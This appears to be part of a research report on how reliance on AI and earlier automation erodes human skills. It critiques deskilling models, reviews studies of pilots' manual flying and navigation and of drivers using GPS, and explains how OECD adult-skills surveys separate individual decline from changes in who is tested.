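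Testing too often is also a problem, because small changes are hard to detect. Suppose unaided scores fall by 0.08 SD a month, and each person's scores on two tests correlate at 0.8. A firm that retests after one month needs about 490 people for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. After five months the fall is 0.4 SD, and 22 people are enough, as in the earlier example of the accountants. A team of 22 that tests every month will learn little from any two consecutive tests and should look at the trend across several. If a fall of 0.4 SD would already be dangerous, five months is too long to wait, and the team needs a more precise test, such as one with more items.

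### A model with a point of no return

All these rates describe disuse, whereas two models from 2026 describe decline under AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, represent human capability as H, from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI as D. Capability changes over time according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first term represents learning, with speed α. People learn only from the tasks they do themselves, which are a fraction 1 − D of the total, and they learn fastest at middling levels of skill. The small constant ε lets someone with no skill start learning. The second term represents forgetting, which increases with delegation. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own and when others around them delegate.

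Park and colleagues estimated β for medicine from the Polish colonoscopy study, in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 21% of its earlier level in about 12 weeks. If D = 1, the learning term disappears and capability decays exponentially, so β = −ln(1 − 0.21) / 12, or about 0.02 per week. Putting this value back into the model gives back the 21% fall, since exp(−0.02 × 12) ≈ 0.787. The match is no evidence for the model, because Park and colleagues chose β to produce that figure and could have found some β to match any fall over any period.

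Many curves pass through the same two points. Every curve in the table starts at 100 and reaches 79 at week 12.

| Shape of the decline | Week 12 | Week 26 | Week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β = 0.02 | 79 | 59 | 35 |
| Straight line | 79 | 55 | 9 |
| Power curve, steep and then flatter | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| One drop, then no change | 79 | 79 | 79 |

After a year the doctors might have lost a fifth of their detection rate or nearly all of it, and the data at week 12 fit both equally well. If a change in patients caused the fall, the rate could also return to 100. One more test at week 52 would rule out several of these curves. Park and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from a single time point have "zero degrees of freedom", so no data are left to check the curve.

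In the estimate for medicine, the doctors still did some examinations without AI, so D was below 1 and β would have to be higher than 0.02 per week to produce the same fall. Even at 0.02, the half-life is about eight months, not much longer than the 6.5 months for people who had recently learned a skill and then stopped using it. The scales differ, so the comparison is loose, but it would be surprising if specialists who had done thousands of examinations forgot almost that fast while still working. Something other than forgetting, such as lower effort or different patients, may explain part of the fall.

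The other three estimates also go further than their data support. For satellite navigation, Park and colleagues turned a correlation of −0.68 between use and memory into a 30% decline, although a correlation doesn't measure how much anyone lost. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on one kind of task as a 38% loss of capability. The estimate for education comes from the Turkish pupils who practised with a chatbot, whose lower marks probably reflect never learning the skill more than forgetting it.

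In Park and colleagues' simulations of 100 people, average capability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. They put the threshold at about 0.85, where capability fell most steeply, and found it between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the settings. They measure K as an AI's benchmark scores divided by those of human experts, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.94 to 0.96 for models from 2024 and 2025. By this measure, AI passed the threshold years ago, but the simulation's steps don't correspond to weeks or years, so we can't tell from it when the collapse should have appeared.

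Park and colleagues also describe the loss as practically irreversible, but recovery in their model, though slow, is much faster than they say. They state that people starting from zero would need about 2,000 time units without AI to reach half of full capability. It would take only 1,000 even if learning stayed at its very slow initial pace, and in their equation learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation with their values, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, gives about 92 time units. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a recovery time of 77.8 for the same ε.

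The equation also leaves out relearning savings, the time people save when they relearn a skill they once had. It makes the speed of learning depend only on current skill, so a veteran who has faded to 0.3 learns no faster than a novice who has just reached 0.3. Early studies such as Swift's suggest that the veteran would learn faster. That makes a point of no return less plausible for people who once had the skill, though it remains more plausible for a population whose skilled members have retired.

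Park and colleagues say that the threshold is a hypothesis and that current evidence does not support it. To test it, researchers would have to give the same people unaided tests on at least four dates, at sites whose AI systems differ in capability, and continue testing after some sites removed the AI. If there were a threshold, scores would differ sharply between sites with slightly different systems, and if the decline were irreversible, scores would stay low after the AI was removed.

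### A model in which people try less

Aouad and colleagues, whose model of hidden skill loss appeared in the first section, also reach a pessimistic result for skill that has no point of no return. They divide skill into levels, and people move up more often when they put in more effort but move down at a constant rate whatever they do. AI help reduces the effort people need to finish a task, so they move up less often.

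In an invented example, workers have a skill level of 1, 3 or 5 and add effort until skill, effort and AI help total at least 8. Each year, a worker's chance of falling a level is 20%, and the chance of rising a level is 5% plus 5 percentage points per unit of effort. Without AI, workers at the three levels put in 7, 5 and 3 units of effort. With an AI that contributes 4 units, they put in 3, 1 and 0.

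| Share of workers in the long run | Skill 1 | Skill 3 | Skill 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| With AI | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Average output still rises, from 8 to 8.2, because the AI does so much of the work. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in their model, more AI help always raises the share of people at or below any given skill level or leaves it unchanged.

The result describes the long run, which can take years to reach. In the example, the share of workers at the top level falls from 50% to 43% in the first year and is still 29% after five years, compared with a final 20%. A single retest after a year would miss most of the decline. Reporting only average skill could also mislead, because Aouad and colleagues show that people can split into high- and low-skill groups when the AI is unreliable and they differ in how well they handle its errors. Reporting the share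 of people at each level would reveal such a split.

Data could contradict some of the model's assumptions. One is that skill decays at the same rate at every level, although overlearned skills may fade more slowly. Another is that people learn only through their own effort, while the customer-support agents described earlier seem to have learned from an AI's suggestions. In the basic version, people also ignore how today's shortcuts affect tomorrow's skill, though Aouad and colleagues report that most of their findings also hold for people who plan ahead. The shift towards lower skill does not depend on how fast skills decay, but their proof that output eventually falls requires rapid decay. They think this fall is more likely with newly acquired, advanced skills than with basic ones.

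Researchers could test these assumptions by randomly assigning people different amounts of AI help, recording how long they work on each task and how many attempts they make, and testing them without AI several times a year. If people who put in the same effort improve at different rates depending on how much AI help they get, then effort is not the only thing that affects learning.

Removing the AI would help tell the two models apart. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the long-run distribution depends only on the AI help that people have now, so the workers in the example would gradually return to 17%, 33% and 50%. In Park and colleagues' model, people who had fallen far enough would stay near the bottom for a long time. An organisation that pauses its AI system could collect this evidence by repeating the unaided test every few months during the pause, with a comparison group to show how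 much of any recovery comes from the testing itself.

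## What earlier automation did to pilots' and drivers' skills

Autopilots and satellite navigation took over parts of flying and driving long before chatbots existed, and researchers have tested both pilots and drivers without these aids. The evidence on pilots is better, because researchers can safely switch off the automation in a simulator and score pilots against licensing standards.

### Pilots who stopped flying

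Researchers first studied how long pilots could go without flying before their skills declined. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots until they were proficient at instrument flying, which relies on the cockpit instruments instead of the view outside, and retested them after four months without flying. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), pilots who had learned the "hand-eye" skills well (scanning the instruments and moving the controls) had kept them. However, they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

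Because the same pilots took both tests, the study shows a decline from a baseline, which few later studies can do. But it came from not flying at all, rather than from automation.

Mengelkoch and colleagues used their findings to advise the regulators who set recent-experience rules, which limit how long a pilot can go without practice. The rules still reflect the difference between the two kinds of skill. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot can fly by sight without passengers after almost two years of inactivity, but can fly by instruments, which demands more mental work, after only six months or less.

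These limits suit a pilot who has not flown for a while, but they are of little use for assessing one who flies every week while the autopilot does most of the work.

### Pilots who fly with the automation on

Casner and colleagues tested US airline pilots of this second type. A modern airliner has several automatic systems that take over different skills. The autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director shows the pilot which way to move the controls. The flight management computer handles navigation by working out the route, tracking the aircraft's position and switching to the next leg at each waypoint. Another system warns the crew when an instrument fails.

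Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots volunteered to fly in a simulator at a NASA research centre. They had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, including 623 in the previous year. In the simulator, they flew into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used, while the researchers switched off different systems. An experienced 747 pilot sat beside them and carried out routine requests but offered no advice.

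The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. On the arrival, they strayed substantially from 13 of the 144 assigned courses, speeds and altitudes with the autopilot and flight director both off, compared with 5 of 144 with full automation. These differences were not statistically significant. Hand-flying was weakest in the missed approach, the climb away from the runway when a landing cannot go ahead. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, pilots were more than 10 knots off 12 of the 32 assigned speeds, compared with 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's text and table appear inconsistent about which condition was worse.

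The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. They had to use radio beacons, as they had all learned to do in training, and follow a printed chart.

| Task without the flight computer | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Keep to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Keep to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
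| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Find the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 (38%) |

Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without any of these errors. Casner and colleagues argue that the pilots still knew how the equipment works, since nearly all of them tuned the beacon and reached it. The serious errors happened when pilots failed to go back to the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots read a lower altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it.

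The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and made instruments fail. Every pilot remarked on a faulty altimeter, but five did not check it against the others in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. Seven of the 11 who did check also left it. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose in response, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning between 4 and 13 times. Those who said they practised puzzling failures in their airline's training did no better, perhaps because the training covers only a few familiar failures.

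Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. With the flight computer on, the pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they had to navigate for themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots stay in practice if they keep following what the computer does, and lose the ability to do it themselves if they stop.

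The correlation of 0.56 comes from only 16 pilots, so its confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. Tiredness or lower ability might also cause both the drifting off and the mistakes. To test the explanation, researchers would need to have some pilots monitor the computer more closely for several months, then compare their unaided navigation with other pilots'. Casner and colleagues doubt that people can be trained to concentrate on a system that hardly ever fails.

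The study also lacks a baseline. All 16 pilots said they had trained a good deal with radio beacons and had not practised with them since, so it's reasonable to suppose they were once better. But nobody has their earlier scores, and the paper gives no error rates for the eight tasks with the computer on.

### Recent practice and hand-flying

Other researchers found more trouble with hand-flying than Casner and colleagues did. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from a large European airline. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, and the first officers 16.6. The airline assigned pilots to the simulator at random, because volunteers tend to be better than average, but volunteers replaced two captains who reported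 sick.

Each pilot flew an early-morning approach to Munich in the simulator. After they abandoned the first attempt, a scripted fault disabled the autopilot, and they had to land by hand without the flight director. Two guide beams mark the correct path to the runway, one horizontally and one vertically. Licensing rules allow a deviation of up to one "dot" on the cockpit display. Seven of the 27 captains (26%) and two of the 30 first officers (7%) exceeded the limit and would have failed a licence check. These counts are small, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two rates runs from about zero to 38 percentage points. The average size of the deviations, which uses more of the data, was more than twice as large among the captains.

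The first officers flew more accurately than the captains, although they had logged about 3,400 flying hours and the captains about 15,000. The captains were also 20 years older on average, had left flight school 20 years earlier, and flew an Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the first officers' A320. Their last two simulator sessions had concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. Haslbeck and colleagues deliberately chose two extreme groups, which makes a difference easier to detect but harder to explain.

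In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, including captains and first officers from both short-haul and long-haul fleets. Fleet was the best predictor of performance, with long-haul pilots doing worse. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than time since flight school, total flying hours or hours on the same type of aircraft. Rank cannot explain the difference between fleets because both included captains and first officers, but pilots were not randomly assigned to fleets and the aircraft differed.

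Ebbatson's doctoral thesis on British pilots, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), came to a similar conclusion. An examiner judged that a significant proportion of the pilots performed poorly on a demanding manual flying task. The amount of recent hand-flying influenced their performance, especially how well they held their airspeed, but longer-term experience did not. Ebbatson also recorded the pilots' control movements as well as the aircraft's path. Control movements can show differences that the path does not, because two pilots can keep a heavy aircraft on the same path, one with a few smooth movements and the other with constant corrections. The equivalent for office work might be to record how often people revise an answer as well as whether it is right.

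The two studies used different standards, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the mostly intact hand-eye skills of the 747 pilots. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale. The licence limit is one dot, about half that distance on these displays, so a pilot could pass their test and still fail the licence standard. The evidence fits a modest loss of precision in hand-flying and a larger weakness in the mental tasks.

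Pilots may not notice the loss of precision. Haslbeck and colleagues describe a simulator study by Gillen (2008) in which airline pilots overrated their own skills and performed below the certification standard.

### Group comparisons and retests

Of these studies, only the one from 1971 tested the same pilots twice.

| Study | Comparison | Same people retested? | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
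| Mengelkoch and colleagues | Before and after four months without flying | Yes | Decline through disuse |
| Casner and colleagues | The same pilots with and without automation, at one date | No | Unaided capability at that date |
| Haslbeck and colleagues | Long-haul captains and short-haul first officers | No | A gap between groups |
| *Flying the Needles* | Four groups, by fleet and rank | No | A gap between fleets that rank doesn't explain |
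| Ebbatson | Pilots with more and less recent hand-flying | No | A link between practice and performance |
| Gillen | Pilots' self-ratings and their simulator results | No | Overconfidence, and performance below the standard |

Comparing long-haul with short-haul pilots can overstate or understate the skill lost to automation and lack of practice. It overstates the loss if long-haul pilots always flew less precisely, and understates it if short-haul pilots, who also use autopilots, have lost some skill too. Comparing captains with the licence standard has a similar problem. A quarter of those in the simulator fell short, but this doesn't show whether as many would have done so 20 years earlier.

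Airlines are better placed than most employers to fill this gap. The pilots in the European study had four simulator sessions a year, and every airline keeps records of its pilots' checks. If an airline included one hand-flown approach and one leg without the flight computer in the same session each year, and recorded the size of each deviation instead of only pass or fail, it would soon have a record of the same pilots' unaided capability over time.

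### Grounded crews and hand-flying since the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic grounded far more pilots than any study could have. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *COVID-19 SR Portfolio Safety Issue Assessment* (August 2021) examined the danger that skills and knowledge would fade through lack of recent practice. It notes that the long gap affected many aviation staff at once, unlike ordinary sick leave or sabbaticals. A pilot returning from illness can fly with a colleague who is in practice, but that is harder to arrange when most of the crew have been away.

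Early reports described serious mistakes by pilots returning after months without flying. Whitley and Kotoky (2021), in *Pilots haven't flown in months, and they're making mistakes once back in the cockpit*, described a pilot who forgot to start the second engine before take-off and had to abandon the attempt. Another, back after seven months, realised almost too late that the landing gear was still up. General Aviation News' *Use it or lose it* (2021) reported that research by Rajee Olaganathan at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University found 50% more pilot errors after the 2020 shutdown.

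Both incidents involved forgotten steps in a procedure, and procedural skill also faded in the 1971 study, but two incidents are weak evidence. The increase in errors is harder to interpret. Pilots returned to an industry in crisis, and money worries and personal stress can cause mistakes even when skills have not declined. Airlines everywhere cut their flights at about the same time, so there was no obvious group of similar pilots who had kept flying normally to compare them with.

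*The role of self study in addressing competency decline among airline pilots* surveyed 234 grounded pilots. They had expected to lose manual flying skill above all, but reported regaining it quickly once they were back at work, while some other kinds of proficiency took significantly longer to recover. This matches the simulator evidence that hand-eye skills are more durable. However, the pilots were assessing themselves, and Gillen's results are a reason to treat such assessments with care.

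For pilots who are flying normally, regulators have mostly relied on advice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to promote hand-flying where appropriate. Many airlines let their pilots switch the automation off for practice, but the 747 pilots rarely took full advantage. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, and only two did so with both off. Pilots who follow the flight director's cues by hand practice manual control but leave much of the instrument scanning to the machine, so Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps scanning skills sharp.

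Flight-data monitoring may also discourage pilots from practicing manual flying. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand on ordinary flights because they don't want to trigger alerts in the system that records their flight data. At one large airline, flight data showed that 30% of pilots used the rudder excessively and repeatedly after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. This figure covers one airline at one time, so it doesn't show whether pilots have become worse, but the airline could check by applying the same analysis to recordings from earlier years.

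### Drivers who use satellite navigation

Drivers, unlike pilots, have no licence check that tests whether they can find their way, so researchers have had to build their own tests. Dahmani and Bohbot's *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020) is the study most often cited as evidence that satellite navigation (GPS) erodes this skill. They tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, and asked them in detail about their lifetime GPS use.

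The drivers had to find objects in two computer-generated mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees. People can solve such a maze by learning where the objects lie in relation to several landmarks, which builds a mental map, or by memorising a series of moves, such as "at the pyramids, go left". Following GPS instructions resembles memorising moves, so Dahmani and Bohbot expected heavy GPS users to rely less on mental maps. They tested this by rearranging the paths so that the memorised moves no longer worked.

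Dahmani and Bohbot found that drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did worse on five of 11 measures, including drawing a map of one maze and noticing landmarks. The correlations were weak, between −0.20 and −0.26, so GPS use accounted for about 4% to 7% of the differences between people. Because they had predicted the direction of the effect, Dahmani and Bohbot used one-sided confidence intervals, which exclude zero more easily. With the usual two-sided formula, all five intervals include zero.

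About three years later, the researchers invited everyone back. They had not planned a follow-up, many of the drivers had been students who had since moved away, and only 13 returned. Those who had used GPS for more hours in the meantime had a worse change in score on three of the 11 measures. The correlation was −0.68 for a test of whether people could learn from their mistakes after the paths had changed, −0.52 for map drawing, and −0.32 for the number of landmarks they used.

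In a sample of 13, a correlation generally has to be large to be statistically significant, so the size of these correlations is weak evidence of a strong effect. After controlling for people's earlier scores and earlier GPS use, a correlation must reach a size of about 0.5 to be significant on a one-sided test, or 0.6 on a two-sided one. If the true correlation were −0.2, any significant result would therefore be at least 2.5 times too large. Dahmani and Bohbot calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the data, which works poorly with so few people. The usual formula gives −0.91 to −0.14 for the strongest result, but the intervals for map drawing (−0.85 to 0.12) and landmarks (−0.77 to 0.35) include zero. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.2 takes about 190 people.

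The result also compares drivers with each other, and indicates that heavy users lost more, or gained less, than light users. This could be true even if the group as a whole had not declined. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions because some of the correlations may be accidental, but they call a causal link likely.

A small Czech study had both a baseline and a comparison group. Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018), in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*, gave 17 people glasses that displayed GPS directions and asked them to use these for at least three hours a week over three months. Another 16 people found their way on foot without GPS. Both groups explored a virtual city before and after this period, and the researchers found no effect on unaided navigation.

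This null result is also weak evidence. The glasses group used the GPS for about 33 hours in total, far less than many drivers do in a few years. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 SD or more, even if people's scores before and after correlated at 0.8. People who were able and willing to wear the device joined the glasses group, so those who already wore spectacles went into the comparison group. Fajnerová and colleagues found slightly weaker links between brain regions involved in navigation, but they ran more than 120 comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they present the finding as exploratory.

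Pooling studies should help with small samples. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) found 23 studies and combined the figures from 18.

| Outcome | Correlation with GPS use (95% CI) |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of an environment, such as drawing a map of it | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.08) |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 (−0.39 to −0.12) |
| Wayfinding, such as reaching a destination efficiently | 0.07 (−0.28 to 0.41) |

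None of these rows is a clean measure of capability decline. In many of the experiments on environmental knowledge, people explored a place with or without GPS and then answered questions about it. If GPS users remember less, they have failed to learn one neighbourhood, but they may be as able as ever to learn the next one. Two of the six experiments of this kind favoured GPS, two favoured the comparison group and two found no difference. The studies that asked people about their everyday GPS use gave more consistently negative results, but in those studies poor navigators may have chosen to use GPS more.

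The row on wayfinding mostly describes aided performance. Eight of the nine experiments measured people while they were using GPS, and six of those eight found that it helped. The ninth, the Czech study, tested people before and after. Miola and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well GPS users find their way without the device, which is what a withdrawal test would measure. They also rated about 70% of the 23 studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias. The lack of a clear link between GPS use and wayfinding is not reassuring, because researchers have hardly looked for one in unaided people.

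### Whether poor navigators use GPS more

Even if GPS did no harm, its use would be linked to poor navigation if people who get lost easily used it more. Suppose that half of 100 drivers are good navigators who score 80 on a test, and half are poor ones who score 60. If 40 of the poor navigators and 20 of the good ones use GPS heavily, the heavy users average about 67 and the light users 75, although nobody has lost any skill.

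Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule this out by asking drivers to rate their own sense of direction. Drivers who had used GPS for more hours did not rate themselves lower (correlation 0.07), so the researchers concluded that heavy users had not turned to GPS to make up for a poor sense of direction. But this check works only if self-ratings reflect real ability, and in their data they did not. Drivers who rated themselves highly did slightly worse than others on the rearranged paths of one maze, and self-ratings were unrelated to every measure on the other. If the invented drivers' ratings were this unreliable, a researcher using the same check would find no problem and would blame GPS for the 8 points.

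The check on the follow-up was even weaker. Dahmani and Bohbot reasoned that if failing ability had driven people to GPS, those who used it more would have come to rate their own ability lower. They found no significant correlation, but the confidence interval ran from −0.92 to 0.98, so the data were compatible with almost any relationship. A more informative check would have tested whether people's maze scores at the first test predicted their GPS use over the next three years.

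Other studies suggest that poor navigators, or at least unconfident ones, do rely on GPS more. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, surveyed 249 people, mostly students. Those who felt more dependent on GPS rated their sense of direction lower (a correlation of −0.56) and were more anxious about finding their way. People reported using GPS less in places they knew, whether their sense of direction was good or bad. Their most common reason for using it was to check travel times and traffic, which they couldn't learn just from knowing the route.

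Only 61 of the 249 took a navigation test, in which they learned the layout of a virtual campus. Those who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (−0.34, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.60 to −0.01), but their performance showed no clear link to how often they used it, whether for turn-by-turn directions or any other purpose. A scale that asks people whether they need GPS will partly measure how well they navigate without it, so we should expect some correlation whether dependence causes poor navigation or the reverse. Topete and colleagues say that their data cannot show which causes the other, and that the two might reinforce each other.

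Most older drivers learned to find their way decades before GPS, which makes them a useful comparison. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025) studied 895 British drivers aged 65 and over. Those who used GPS more often rated their sense of direction lower, but did no worse on tests of orientation and memory. If GPS had substantially eroded their skills, the tests should have shown it. The pattern fits better with people using GPS because they lack confidence. GPS users also drove more, about 6,900 miles a year compared with 5,500 for non-users, and this difference in driving held among weaker navigators too. Someone who would otherwise stop driving to unfamiliar places may get more practice at finding the way with GPS than without it.

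Some evidence still points to harm. Topete and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Toru Ishikawa in which people who had used in-car navigation more over the years found their way less efficiently and remembered routes less well, even after allowing for their self-rated sense of direction and spatial aptitude. They note that the navigation test had only three trials. However, *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* (Dolan, 2024) reports a study that found no link between reliance on GPS and wayfinding ability.

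There is good evidence that people learn less about a route when a device guides them along it. Years of this could plausibly weaken their navigation skill, but nobody has shown this convincingly. Randomly assigning the amount of GPS use, or measuring skill before people adopt it, would show whether GPS use weakens skill or people with weaker skill use GPS more. A later section explains how such designs work.

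### What carries over to AI

AI systems for office work mostly take over mental tasks, so the pilots' navigation errors are a closer guide to their effects than the pilots' steady hand-flying. The errors are another reason to score planning, monitoring and checking separately, because someone who can still operate every tool may do badly at all three, as many of the 747 pilots did after tuning their beacons correctly. Each skill will fade at different rates in different occupations, and the studies of pilots cannot be used to predict those rates.

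The amount of recent unaided practice is also worth recording for each person, with a date. The long-haul captains had more than four times the first officers' flying hours but were less accurate, so seniority is a poor guide to who needs testing first. This qualifies the advice to retest recent trainees sooner because veterans have learned their skills more deeply. A veteran who has not done a task alone for a year may be worse at it than a trainee who did it last week. Pilots can follow advice to practise while still leaving part of the work to a machine, so the record should specify which functions of the AI were off.

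Only 13 drivers, about a quarter, returned for the follow-up in Montreal, which shows how easily a study can lose the data it most needs. An organisation that wants to measure decline should ask people at the baseline to consent to a later test, keep their contact details up to date, and decide in advance how many have to return. If it expects only a quarter to return, it has to test about 760 people at the baseline to have 190 at the follow-up. The baseline can also show whether the people who later used the AI most were weaker to begin with.

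## How to follow a whole population over the years

A profession can lose capability without any of its members getting worse, when people who have a skill retire and people who never learned it replace them. Researchers can follow a population in two ways. A repeated survey tests a new random sample each time, so it shows how the average has changed but not how any individual has. A panel retests the same people, so it shows how much each of them has changed but leaves out everyone who arrived later.

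### Splitting a fall into two parts

If a population keeps the same size, the change in its average is

s × (change among those who stay) + (1 − s) × (entrants' average − leavers' average),

where s is the share of people who stay. The first term is change within people and the second is cohort replacement.

Suppose a firm replaces half its workforce over ten years. The entrants are 0.4 SD weaker than the people who left, and those who stay lose 0.2 SD. The average falls by 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.3 SD. Two thirds of that fall comes from entrants who never learned the skill as well as the people they replaced, so refresher courses for the long-serving staff could recover at most a third of it.

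The same firm would get a different answer from each design.

| Design | Fall it would report | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of the original staff | 0.2 SD | How good the newcomers are |
| Fresh sample at each date | 0.3 SD | Whether anyone lost a skill |
| Fresh samples, split by date of joining | 0.2 SD among earlier staff, 0.4 SD among newcomers | Whether the people who left were typical |

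Splitting fresh samples by joining date is cheap, but it works only if leavers and stayers were equally skilled at the start. If the stayers started 0.1 SD above the average, with the leavers 0.1 SD below it, and then lost 0.2 SD, they would now be 0.1 SD below the old average. The survey would show only half of their loss, while a panel would show all of it.

The split also depends on what normally happens when a workforce turns over. Entrants are usually weaker than the leavers they replace, and stayers usually improve. Suppose that before the AI arrived, entrants were 0.2 SD weaker than leavers while stayers gained 0.2 SD, so the average stayed the same. Compared with that pattern, today's stayers are 0.4 SD lower and today's entrants 0.2 SD lower. The total effect is still 0.3 SD, but now two thirds of it comes from the stayers. A firm therefore needs records of at least one earlier period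 of turnover before it decides whom to train.

### Keeping a survey comparable

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs two of the main repeated surveys. One, the Survey of Adult Skills, tests the literacy and numeracy of people aged 16 to 65 in their homes, with an interviewer present. The first cycle ran in three rounds between 2011 and 2017, and the second in 2022–23. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares results from the two cycles for the 27 countries and economies that took part in both.

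The OECD changed the test between cycles because adults now read more on screens, but it repeated a substantial number of the old questions to link the two versions. If adults in 2023 do worse on the repeated questions than adults did in 2012, analysts attribute the difference to ability. They can then use the 2023 adults' answers to the new questions to estimate how hard those questions are, which puts both tests on one scale.

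This link has an error of its own, since a different set of shared items would have given a slightly different answer. The OECD adds this linking error to the uncertainty of each change:

standard error of the change = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + L²),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two averages and L is the linking error. With invented values of 1 point for each average and 3 points for the link, the result is 3.3 points instead of 1.4, and a country would have to move by about 6.5 points instead of 2.8 before the change was statistically significant. Testing more people doesn't reduce L. More shared items would.

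The way people take a test can change too. About a quarter of respondents in the first cycle worked on paper and the rest on laptops, while everyone in the second used a tablet. The OECD's trials suggested that the formats were comparable. In its trials for the first cycle, it assigned people to paper or computer at random. An employer introducing a new format can do the same on a small scale by giving the old one again to a random half of its staff.

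Comparisons over time also need to cover the same groups of people. In the second cycle, interviewers began collecting basic information on people who could not speak the test language, and the OECD used it to estimate their scores. The first cycle had not covered these people. Including them only in 2023 would have made literacy appear to fall even if nobody's skills had changed, so the OECD left them out of every comparison over time.

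### What the adult survey found

The OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024) reports that literacy rose in 2 of 27 countries and economies, held steady in 14 and fell in 11. Numeracy rose in 8, held steady in 12 and fell in 7. On a 500-point scale, literacy fell by 28 points in Lithuania and 23 in Korea but rose by 15 in Finland. Poland had the largest fall, 31 points, but the OECD warns that many Polish respondents answered in unusual ways. The United States lost 12 points in literacy and 7 in numeracy.

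ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the survey's second cycle was under way or about to start, so generative AI can explain almost none of the falls. The survey also cannot show when they happened, because it covered most countries only twice, about 11 years apart.

In some countries, scores fell partly because the population changed. Older people and immigrants score lower on average, and in many countries both groups have grown. To remove this effect, the OECD reweighted the 2023 sample so that its mix of ages, sexes and immigrant backgrounds matched the first cycle. This reduced Austria's fall in literacy from 11.9 points to 5.6, which was no longer statistically significant. In most countries the adjustment made little difference.

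Comparing people with the same level of education over the years can mislead, because more people now have degrees, and that alone can lower the average of every group even if nobody's score changes. Literacy fell among people with a degree in 13 countries and economies and rose only in Finland, but this doesn't necessarily mean that universities have got worse. Suppose three people without degrees score 200, 240 and 260, and two with degrees score 300 and 320. If the person who scores 260 gets a degree and learns nothing from it, the average without degrees drops from 233 to 220 and the average with degrees from 310 to 293. A firm would see the same thing if it promoted more of its junior staff to senior grades and then tracked each grade separately.

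Grouping people by birth year is safer, because it never changes. The OECD compared people who were 44 to 54 in the first cycle with different people, born in the same years, who were 55 to 65 in the second, leaving out recent immigrants. Literacy in this group fell by about 40 points in Korea and Poland but only 11 in the Flemish part of Belgium. These falls suggest that individuals lost skill. We can learn about schooling by comparing 16- to 24-year-olds in the two cycles. Their literacy rose in England, Finland and Norway but fell in eight countries, where young people had presumably learned less than their predecessors.

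### Retesting the same Germans

Germany went further than any other country by giving the adult test to the same people again. *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) uses the results of 3,263 people who took it in 2011–12 and again in 2015, about three and a half years later.

In the panel, average literacy rose until age 46 and then fell slightly, while average numeracy peaked at 41 and fell more steeply. A survey taken at a single date makes skills appear to decline from about age 30, because older people score lower than younger ones. Much of that apparent decline was a difference between generations. An employer that tested all its staff on one day could likewise mistake a difference between generations for the effect of age.

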